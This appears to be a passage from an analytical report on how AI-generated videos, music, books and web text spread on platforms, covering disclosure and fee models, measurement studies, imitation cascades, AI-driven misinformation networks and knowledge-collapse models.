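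*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the decision to disclose the use of AI. Viewers value a work less if it has an AI label, and less still if the platform reveals that its maker hid the use of AI. Suppose an AI video would earn $10 without a label, $7 with one, and $5 if the platform caught its maker hiding it. If the platform catches half of the makers who hide their use of AI, those who hide it earn $7.50 on average, more than they would by disclosing it. A $2 fine for those caught lowers that average to $6.50, so makers would earn more by disclosing.

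In the model, mandatory disclosure is best for the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI-generated works are poor, the rule discourages AI use but doesn't improve the works. If they are very good, labels put viewers off valuable material. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to looser checks and eventually to no checks. Creators as a group lose from mandatory disclosure even when the platform gains.

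Wu and colleagues don't model copying, but a label's effect on a cascade is easy to estimate. If labels cut a format's total income by 30 percent, the number of $1 copies it could support would fall from 10,000 to 7,000. That drop is small compared with the hundredfold increase from cheaper production. The effect might be even smaller for fruit dramas, since most viewers can tell without a label that the talking fruit wasn't filmed.

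Charging creators for using AI would have a stronger effect. Chaimanowong cites a 2025 model by Yuan and colleagues in which a platform should do this because otherwise so many low-quality creators adopt AI that better ones leave. A fee of $1 per video would halve the number of copies that cost $1 to make, to 5,000, and a fee of $9 would cut it to 1,000. But the fee would also apply to experiments. The musical about tax inspectors cost 50 cents to make and had expected earnings of $1, so a $1 fee would make it unprofitable, while thousands of copies of the current hit would still cover their costs.

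## What platform data show and what they cannot show

A platform has to know how much AI-generated material it carries before it can tell whether labels, fees or removals are working. Published counts measure uploads (the works people post), exposure (the works a platform shows its audience) or consumption (the works people watch, hear or buy). AI-generated works can make up a large share of one and a tiny share of another.

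### Images and short videos

An early study of exposure, published by Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein in 2024, described more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image drew 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on the site in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook also recommended such images to people who didn't follow the pages. Because DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that posted AI images, their study could show that the images reached huge audiences, but not what share of the feed was AI images.

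Kapwing, which kept the list of slop channels, estimated that share by opening new accounts. A platform knows almost nothing about a new user, so its first recommendations aren't tailored to her tastes. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts on a new YouTube account, or 21 percent, were AI-generated. It classed 165, or 33 percent, as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality videos that people often make with AI. The two groups may overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

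Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeated the exercise on TikTok with data from May 2026. This time 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 percent, were AI slop. (One of the report's headings gives the share as one in three, which doesn't match its own count.) Kapwing also examined 10,742 featured videos from the pages of popular tags in 20 categories. There, the share of slop ranged from 1.3 percent in fashion to 57.4 percent in the children's category, which supplied 2,000 of the videos. The subheading of The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* mistakenly attributes the finding about new users to the 10,742 videos, although the article itself distinguishes the two samples.

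Kapwing defines AI slop as careless, low-quality content distributed to collect views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. But its TikTok count included any video with obvious AI visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers. The count would therefore include a carefully made AI animation but miss an AI video that passed for real footage. Kapwing labelled the videos by hand and doesn't report whether a second person checked the labels. It also sells video-editing tools and gains publicity from striking results, although that doesn't make its counts wrong.

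A bigger problem is that each result comes from one account. TikTok adjusts the feed as a person scrolls, so someone who pauses to check whether a video is AI-generated may get more like it. The 500 TikTok videos therefore can't be treated as independent draws, which would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Fifty new accounts in several countries would give a much better estimate. The results also don't show that TikTok has three times as much slop as YouTube, because the tests were seven months apart and AI video tools improved in between.

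Data on video uploads and consumption are thinner. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but that count can't be converted to a share without the total number of videos. In its YouTube report, Kapwing also looked for slop among the 100 top trending channels in each country. South Korea had 11 slop channels, with a combined 8.45 billion views. Kapwing didn't report views for the other 89, so the figure shows that people watched a lot of slop, but not what share of their viewing it made up.

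### Music

The streaming service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and listening. The table combines figures from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, which covers November 2025, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The table covers only tracks that Deezer classifies as fully AI-generated.

| | November 2025 | June 2026 |
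|---|---|---|
| AI tracks received per day | Over 50,000 | About 90,000 |
| Share of uploads | 34% | Over 50% at the peak |
| Share of streams | About 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Fraudulent share of those streams | Up to 70% | Up to 85% (figure for 2025) |

If 85 percent of the AI streams in 2026 were fraudulent, meaning faked to collect royalties, real listening to AI tracks made up only 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. The upload figures imply that Deezer received somewhat under 100,000 non-AI tracks a day in November and around 90,000 at the June peak. AI tracks therefore seem to have mostly added to other music rather than replaced it.

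Low consumption doesn't prove that listeners reject AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. On Deezer, this is partly because the service keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so users rarely come across them by accident.

People who arrive from other services have had more chance to hear AI tracks. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), the company reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Even a small proportion of AI-generated tracks could produce this figure, so it need not reflect much listening. If one track in 1,000 were AI-generated and people chose tracks independently, 57 percent of those with 850 tracks in their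 playlists would have at least one AI-generated track.

Deezer says its detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. It sells the detector to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting high accuracy and large numbers of AI tracks. Its totals are also hard to reconcile with the reported daily rate. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had found 13.4 million of them in 2025, so it would have had to find about 118,000 a day in 2026, well above the reported 90,000. Perhaps the total includes older tracks that Deezer scanned later.

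### Books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language e-books on Amazon by searching each category month by month. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The count is approximate because Amazon rounds the number of results for large searches, to the nearest 10,000 in the biggest categories.

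To find out how many of these books contained AI text, the two economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram's AI detector. They counted a book as containing AI text if the detector found any in the preview. The share of such books was close to zero until 2022, then rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and over 60 percent during 2025. The growth in releases also provides a check on the detector. If people without AI still published 100,000 books a month in late 2025, the other 200,000 would be 67 percent of the total, which is close to the detected share.

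Other records are less clear. Copyright registrations showed no surge between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new books with ISBNs (standard book identifiers) fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, but many self-published authors use neither system. Amazon said its internal figures did not show a tripling but wouldn't share them, according to a report quoted by the data site FlowingData.

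Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as their main measure of consumption, since sales and ratings are highly correlated. In their sample, AI books averaged 5.9 ratings and human-written books averaged 81.9. Much of that gap is due to age, because nearly all the AI books appeared after 2022. Adjusted for age and category, AI books got about 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books.

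Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed daily sales records for 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, almost all self-published, in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran the full texts through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25 percent of its passages. These books made up 20 percent of titles and 12.1 percent of sales around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

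Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure of 20 percent of titles is much lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's figures, but the two studies counted different things. Chakrabarty's team left out books that had hardly sold, looked only at fiction and set a higher threshold. Another 17.1 percent of the team's titles had a smaller amount of AI text. Neither study measured exposure directly, since only Amazon knows which books it showed to which shoppers.

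### Why a large share of AI works doesn't prove copying

Kapwing, Deezer, and Reimers and Waldfogel all counted how many works involved AI, but did not record which works shared a format or who used each format first. Such counts cannot show whether producers imitated one another. If 600 of every 1,000 videos on each of two platforms are AI-generated, the count is the same even if the 600 videos on one platform use 600 different formats and those on the other are all fruit dramas. A count of AI videos would also miss a cascade among people who film everything by hand.

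Chakrabarty and colleagues came closer by counting distinctive phrases from existing books, defined as expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. These phrases covered an average of 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 top earners with no detected AI text. The average was 19.1 percent in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary awards.

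Among the 200 top-earning AI books, those that earned more also had more of this overlap. Books without AI text showed no clear relationship, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Bestselling AI books might contain more borrowed language because their makers imitated popular novels, or because a model learned the phrases in training and produced them for someone who had never read those novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the overlap doesn't establish copying of any particular book.

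### A test for copying

Better evidence of imitation would start with the dates when creators entered a format. Creators who copied a hit must have entered after they could have seen it, and the rate of entry should be higher then than in the weeks before. Their works should also resemble the hit more closely the more often they saw it. Even then, creators who watch many fruit dramas may already have been about to make one, so a researcher needs a comparison with similar creators who didn't see the hit. To measure what AI adds, the researcher also needs some creators to gain or lose access to AI for reasons outside their control.

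A platform could combine all of this in one experiment. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 4,000 people make cartoons, half in a country where the platform has launched an AI video tool and half in a similar country where it hasn't. A courtroom drama with animals becomes a hit. In each country, the platform shows it to 1,000 randomly chosen creators and hides it, along with any copies, from the other 1,000. The table gives the share of creators who post an animal courtroom drama in the two weeks before and after the hit.

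| AI tool available | Creators saw the hit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% | 2% |
| No | Yes | 1% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 1% | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | 1% | 14% |

Without the tool, seeing the hit raises the share from 2 to 5 percent. With the tool, it raises the share from 4 to 14 percent. The extra copying that the tool makes possible is

$$(14-4)-(5-2)=7\text{ percentage points}$$

Of the 13-point rise in the last row, 1 point would have happened anyway, 2 came from the tool and would have occurred even if no one had seen the hit, and 3 came from copying that people would have done without the tool. The remaining 7 points are the estimate for copying that depended on the tool, with a margin of error of about 3 points at 1,000 creators per row. An outsider who saw only the last row might attribute all 13 points to copying with AI.

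The comparison within each country guards against other explanations. For example, if a film about a courtroom full of animals came out in the country with the tool, it would also inspire creators who hadn't seen the hit, so its effect would largely cancel out unless it made people more eager to copy the hit.

The platform could also vary how often creators see the hit. Suppose their next videos have an average similarity to the hit of 0.42 after one showing, 0.47 after three and 0.55 after ten. That would be good evidence of copying if their videos from before the hit showed no such pattern. The shared model can't explain the increase, because everyone in the comparison has it.

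People who get around the restrictions would make the effect look smaller. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, searches there for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose until the ban ended. In the invented example, if 30 percent of the creators without the AI tool got it anyway and then behaved like those who had it, the measured effect would fall from 7 points to 4.9.

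### When AI arrived in some places first

Nobody appears to have run this full experiment, but a tool launch on the petition site Change.org provides part of it. The tool uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in Australia and in the other three countries.

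Before the launch, petitions in both groups followed similar trends. The researchers left out 26 weeks when Change.org was testing the tool on some users. They compared 237,020 petitions from the 65 weeks before those tests with 42,111 from the 11 weeks when only Australia lacked full access. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions from people who had the tool.

To measure homogenization, the researchers calculated the semantic similarity of every pair of petitions posted in the same country and week. Access to the tool raised average similarity by 0.056, or 23 percent of its earlier level of 0.240. Petitions also became about 54 words longer, or roughly half, and used harder vocabulary. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles. Some of the added similarity may come from this shared style and greater length rather than from a change in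 the causes people wrote about.

Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But these petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or get a comment within a month. The share that got a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the drop could be due to chance. People who wrote petitions both before and after the launch showed the same pattern, so new users alone don't explain the changes.

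The petitions also came to resemble earlier successful ones in length, reading level and variety of vocabulary. The tool made those changes, so the writers needn't have read any successful petitions, although the result could easily be mistaken for success-biased copying. The study is therefore good evidence that a shared tool can make works alike, and it shows that growing similarity to past successes doesn't prove that people are imitating them.

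Generative AI may increase variety when it attracts new producers. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 study by Goldberg and Lam, who found that it increased the number of sellers and the variety of products on a large stock-image marketplace, while sharply reducing the output of images made without AI. The new sellers may have brought subjects or styles that the marketplace lacked, whereas participation on Change.org stayed about the same, with much the same people writing with one tool. This explanation is only a possibility, because the two studies also measured different kinds of work.

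*Platform Content Convergence?* (2025) compared Airbnb listings from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found a significant difference in their average similarity. But without a comparison group, the study can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes, such as new hosts or new rules for listings.

Bans can help test what happens when AI use is restricted. By April 2023, 18 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities had prohibited AI-generated answers. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, matched them with similar communities that had no ban. After the bans, people asked 13 percent more questions, but the share that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3 percent. The number of answers per question didn't change. The effects appeared only in communities outside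 science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

People also wrote longer and more sociable questions and answers after the bans. Ma and colleagues did not report whether the answers became more varied, which a study of homogenization would need to measure. The communities chose to impose the bans, partly because they worried about unreliable answers, so they may have differed from communities without bans in ways that matching couldn't remove.

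### Which links of the loop researchers have measured

The evidence is uneven across the steps of an imitation cascade.

| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hit leads its maker to repeat it | Awards given at random, with conflicting results, and studies of sudden hits | Experiments with creators who use AI |
| A visible hit draws in other producers | Dated cases, such as the fruit dramas | A comparison with creators who didn't see the hit |
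| AI tools make works more alike | The Change.org launch | The tool's effect on how often people copy hits |
| The ranking system finds an audience for copies | Platform descriptions and simulations | The exposure a real video gains by resembling a hit |
| Successful copies draw in more producers | Dated sequences of copies | The size of the effect from one round to the next |

Researchers would need to know how many further hits each hit produces to test the whole loop. Suppose a hit inspires 80 copies and 1 percent of them become hits themselves. Each hit then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the craze fades after about five hits in total. If cheaper tools raise the number of copies to 150 and the hit rate stays the same, each hit leads to 1.5 more, and the craze grows until crowding or boredom lowers the rate. Platforms could estimate the number of copies and the hit rate from their records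 of what each creator watched and later posted, but outsiders can usually see only the posts.

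## Effects on news, search and original work

When creators copy a news format, viewers may get false information as well as repetitive videos. Journalists and researchers have documented invented stories that reached millions of people. It is less certain whether low-cost copies reduce what original creators earn or what the public knows.

### Companies fleeing Democratic states

In January 2026 President Donald Trump twice posted a video about Walmart supposedly closing more than 250 stores in California while the state's governor "PANICS". According to the video, Walmart couldn't afford the state's minimum wage of $22 an hour. Dale reports in *Trump twice promotes phony claim that Walmart is closing 250 California stores* that the minimum wage was actually $16.90. Walmart said it planned no such closures and had just opened a new store there.

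In August the news site Semafor described a wave of YouTube videos that typically show a politician panicking as a large company abandons a state or city run by Democrats. Many combine AI narration with stock footage. In one, which had nearly 300,000 views, Wells Fargo leaves California for Florida with $16 billion. Its maker had mixed local reports about a branch closing in Iowa with a Bloomberg article about a new office in South Florida. In other videos, Ford and GM close plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades.

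YouTube removed New York Reports (the channel behind the Wells Fargo video) and several similar channels after Semafor asked about them. The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, says it had already helped YouTube find more than 700 accounts, which the company took down. Many of them had posted false or misleading AI-generated videos about Newsom and California.

A month later, Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced another group of channels to companies run by Caleb Chan, a recent graduate. The hosts posed as independent commentators but were actors reading scripts that seemed to be at least partly AI-written. One job advert offered $26 per video. The group had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Chan described his company as an independent publisher with over 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts.

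YouTube then closed 20 channels, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). The Next Web notes that YouTube closed them under its spam rules, not for inaccuracy, and that both rounds of removals followed press reports.

Much of this repetition came from one business, so it is weak evidence of a cascade among rivals, but it does show producers following engagement. An actor known as Felmon first appeared in videos attacking Trump. When fewer of these videos became popular, his channel stopped posting, and a few weeks later he was attacking Democrats on New York Reports. Chan denies any connection with that channel, although a channel in Chan's network linked to Felmon's earlier show. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether New York Reports copied Chan's format or shared staff with him.

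### Soldiers who ask for a follow

The Facebook page America's Honor began posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by October. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one of its videos. An AI-generated soldier at a lookout post says "Wait, don't scroll", imagines his mother losing him, and asks viewers who support veterans to follow the page. Wilkins says many such videos open with the same greeting.

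The format was already popular in April, when *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) identified 11 accounts specialising in it on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, with 29.6 million views in total. Accounts often reused the same background and script and changed only the soldier. Signs that the videos were AI-generated included nonsense on name tags, a "U.S." with three full stops and a watermark from Google's video generator. One soldier said on 12 April that it was almost Christmas. Some videos carried AI labels, but commenters still seemed to think the soldiers were real.

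All three platforms removed the accounts that Tuquero asked about. Facebook said the pages it removed had not been earning money from the platform, but such pages can also direct followers to shops or scams. Meta, which owns Facebook, later removed three pages about veterans after questions from the Baltimore television station WMAR-2 News. Meta said it couldn't label all AI-generated content because some AI tools don't mark their output and people find ways to remove the marks.

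The format continued after the removals. In November, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (2026) examined a new example, in which drumsticks vanished and medals merged into a uniform. Five detection tools also rated the clip very likely AI-generated. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had already urged the company to improve its detection and labelling in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

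The evidence of harm to viewers is mostly testimony. The head of an organisation for military families told Tuquero that the videos make anxious relatives more afraid. Suspicion of AI fakes can also mislead people. Brookings reports that during the Iran war, some online investigators dismissed authentic images, citing supposed AI detection.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

Someone who doubts a story may look for other reports of it. This helps if the reports are independent, but not if they all come from one script.

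Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a bank is leaving New York, or odds of 1 to 9. She also thinks a channel is three times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. After hearing from *k* independent sources, her odds should be

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times 3^k$$

One report raises her estimate to 25 percent, and five independent reports would raise it to 96 percent. But if five channels read out the same script, the number of independent reports, *k*, is still 1, and her estimate should stay at 25 percent. A creator who treats ten fruit dramas as ten separate hunches also mistakes copies for independent evidence.

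Viewers of the channels that Tani examined had little reason to suspect a common source. The channels had different hosts and names, and one supposedly came from an independent reporter in Canada. A viewer would have had to compare them to notice that seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold" and ten shared the same music.

Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, studied 340 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam, that recycled one another's invented stories. The pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025. They used a single template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. The researchers checked 5,894 posts on pages aimed at Canadians and found that 54 percent were false or unsupported. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*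 (2026) describes another coordinated network, which used AI-written scripts and artificial presenters to cover the war in Ukraine.

Ranking systems may make a similar mistake. Chan wrote on X that the algorithm treats a hashtag as breaking news if 26 accounts post it within ten minutes, and said he had tested this nine times. But he was promoting a service for making clients go viral, and he gave no figures for similar videos posted at different times.

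Fabricated reports can also reach people through search. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites that posed as local news and targeted important US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. If a chatbot combines several such sites in one answer, the reader may not see the shared wording that would reveal a common source. AI rewriting can also hide the source, because it often removes names and numbers.

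These investigations measured views, posts and comments, not beliefs. The same people may well have watched several of Chan's channels, because the audiences had nearly identical profiles and were mostly American men over 55. But a person who watched five videos about a bank leaving New York may not have believed any of them.

### Whether copies take views from originals

Jason Koebler of 404 Media told Michigan Public that AI slop was crushing artists and photographers by diverting attention from them. Many creators no doubt feel this way, but views can also fall for other reasons.

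The number of views an original loses to copies depends on what people would have watched if the copies hadn't existed. Suppose an original video gets 100,000 views and its copies get 300,000. If a fifth of the copies' views would otherwise have gone to the original, it lost 60,000. If the copies also made people curious enough to watch the original 10,000 more times, the net loss is 50,000. A platform could measure the net loss by hiding the copies from randomly chosen viewers and comparing how often they and other viewers watch the original.

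The closest available figure comes from Facebook. Tubefilter reports that views of original Reels (Facebook's short videos) and time spent watching them both roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, after the company took action against spammy and low-quality posts. Some of those views may have come from the posts Facebook demoted, but the company also promotes work it considers original, and total viewing may have grown. Facebook also didn't say that it counts AI-generated videos as low-quality, so the figure can't be used to measure how much viewing AI copies had taken from other creators.

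Goldberg and Lam's study of stock images found a sharp fall in images made without AI, which is evidence that AI can displace other work, though not that the AI images copied the ones they replaced. Tani's finding that Chan's network drew more engagement than the *Washington Post*'s YouTube channel is weaker evidence of displacement, because many of the network's viewers might never have watched the *Post*.

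Advertising money reaches the people who make fabrications. Lavigne and colleagues found that Canadian companies and public bodies unknowingly funded the Facebook network through automated advertising systems. It is unknown how much of that money would otherwise have gone to real news organisations.

### Who pays when good work helps rivals

Original creators may also put less effort into their work if that effort helps their competitors. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, model creators whose AI tools learn from or look up other people's work. Each creator pays for her own effort, but it can improve everyone's videos. In one version, the quality of creator *i*'s work is

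$$Q_i=x_i\left(q_i+\sum_{j\ne i}q_{ij}x_j\right)$$

Here *xᵢ* is her effort (from 0 to 1), *qᵢ* is her ability, and *qᵢⱼ* is how much she benefits from creator *j*'s effort.

Suppose Ana researches and makes history videos, and Ben uses AI to build on them. The quality of Ana's videos is 0.5 times her effort. Ben always works at full effort, and the quality of his videos is 0.1 plus 0.4 times Ana's effort. The table compares two ways of dividing viewers' attention.

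| Ana's effort | Ana's quality | Ben's quality | Ana's share if attention is proportional to quality | Ana's share under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.30 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |

With proportional shares, full effort gains Ana only about 5 percentage points of attention, because it improves Ben's videos too. If his quality had stayed at 0.30, she would have gained 17 points. Suppose the extra effort is worthwhile to her only if she gains more than 10 points. She would then make it if Ben couldn't use her work, but not if he could. When she holds back, both creators' videos are worse, so viewers lose as well.

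In some cases creators never settle on a level of effort, because at least one of them always wants to change theirs. Ohayon and colleagues show that this can happen both when attention is shared proportionally and when the best work gets all of it.

The proposed remedy gives each creator a maximum share of attention and multiplies it by the quality of her own work. The last column assumes a maximum of 50 percent for each creator. Full effort now gains Ana 12.5 points, which outweighs the effort, and improvements to Ben's videos no longer hurt her. Under this kind of rule, there is always a stable outcome that every creator likes at least as much as any other stable outcome.

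The rule has drawbacks. Ana works harder than she did under proportional shares but gets 25 percent of the attention instead of 45. She and Ben together receive half of it, and the platform withholds the rest, for example by showing AI-generated filler. The platform must also be able to measure quality and know who benefits from whose work. Finding the best set of maximum shares is computationally hard in general, although Ohayon and colleagues offer approximate methods for some cases. They measure success by total quality, so two excellent videos count the same whether or not one copies the other's format.

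### Whether public knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make a related prediction about what a whole society knows. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how investments work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as how much risk one investor can bear. Good decisions require both. When people work out their own problems, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares.

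AI that gives accurate personal advice improves individual decisions but also gives people less reason to learn. If they learn much less, general knowledge declines, and learning becomes even less useful. In the model, sufficiently accurate AI can eventually reduce general knowledge to zero.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, summarise the process with a simpler equation:

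$$\text{next stock}=(1-\delta)\times\text{stock}+\lambda\times\text{effort}$$

The stock is the amount of general knowledge, δ is the fraction that becomes outdated or forgotten each year, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. With δ at 0.1, λ at 0.08 and effort at 1, the stock stays at 0.8. If AI leads people to reduce their effort by a tenth, the stock settles at 0.72. But if AI advice is so good that people learn only when the stock is above 0.9, they will stop learning, and the stock will fall by more than half within seven years and keep falling towards zero.

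The result therefore depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats. In that case, later searchers would lose the public answers, but the programmers may have learned as much as before. Licensing rules and legal liability also give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning, and people may spend the time they save on harder problems.

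Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. If AI added 0.02 a year in the example, the stock would fall to 0.2 instead of zero. If it added 0.08, it would fully replace the human contribution. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by extending their model to include new data generated by AI. In that version, the collapse can still occur if those data can't fully replace human effort, but some knowledge survives.

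In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that everyone in a generation is alike and that generations don't overlap. She argues that including older people would change its conclusions about stability. Older people could, for instance, keep teaching what they know after younger people have stopped working things out for themselves.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that nobody has documented a society-wide collapse.

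The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, describes a remedy that starts with a temporary moratorium on AI agents and then permanently caps their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi point out that companies would have little incentive to make their products worse, and prefer the model's other remedy, which is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn. In the model, this always makes people better off.

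In a second model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's learning less accurate on at least one topic.

### What new makers add

AI also helps people make things they couldn't have made before, such as the one-person series *Guixu*. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of customer-support agents in which AI helped the least experienced the most, and an experiment in which professionals wrote faster and better with it. These studies measured individual workers' performance, so they don't show whether the public gets a wider choice. The stock-image marketplace offers more direct evidence, since variety there grew as new sellers arrived.

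Translation can bring works to people who don't speak the original language. But many of the AI-dubbed videos that Tang and Wikström studied were taken from other people, so the original creators may have earned nothing from them.

Whether an audience benefits from having more producers depends partly on how easily people can find the new work. Suppose a platform grows from 1,000 works to 10,000, and the number of original ones rises from 100 to 200. With a good ranking system, a viewer has twice as many original works to choose from. If she browses at random, she will find one in every 50 works instead of one in every 10. Her reactions can help the system find dramas she enjoys, but they are a poor guide to whether a news story is true, such as a report that a bank is leaving New York.

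## Effects on the data that train future models

Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of its crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 to estimate the share containing text that AI wrote or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and about 24 percent by August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The August 2026 share is still far below a 2022 Europol estimate, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.

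The team also ranked websites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when other well-linked sites link to it. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, the figure was 27.5 percent. A developer who trained a model only on the most central sites would still collect AI text on about one page in nine. AI text was also more common on pages only in English (33 percent) than on pages with no English (17 percent).

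### Correcting for detector errors

AI detectors wrongly flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. If a detector's sensitivity is the fraction of AI pages it catches, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of human pages it flags, the true share of AI pages is

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

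Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages. It caught about 72.5 percent of the English examples in collections of known AI text. At these rates, the true share of AI pages would be 23 percent if the detector flagged 20 percent of pages, and 8 percent if it flagged 10 percent. The full model makes this kind of correction separately for different languages and types of site.

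The open detector seems to have flagged the old pages by mistake. The team ran a more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 pages from the same period. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 the open detector had flagged.

The detector's sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of webpages known to be AI-written. It caught only 36 percent of the non-English AI texts in a test collection that had no French, Spanish or Japanese. The team used a second detector on pages with English, but it did little better than chance on them, so the estimate depends mainly on the first detector. The reported range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent therefore probably understates the uncertainty. The estimate also leaves out very short pages and most large social platforms, so it doesn't apply to TikTok captions or videos.

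### Why other estimates differ

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also used Common Crawl, but only its English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive had newly saved. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, counted only new articles.

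| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-written) |

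Much of the spread comes from the difference between new pages and all pages, since the web is full of writing that predates ChatGPT. The 35 percent figure for dated pages is only a rough guide to new pages in general. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in its study had a publication date, and those pages weren't a random selection.

The gap between 10 and 33 percent for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams applied the same open detector to the same archive. Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages, but correcting for missed AI pages at the rate found in the tests would raise its figure only to about 13 percent. Some of the remaining gap may be due to differences in method. The teams set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Pew analysed all the body text, whereas Visokay's team removed menus and other standard material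 and excluded short pages. Until somebody applies both methods to the same pages, the English share is uncertain by a factor of about three.

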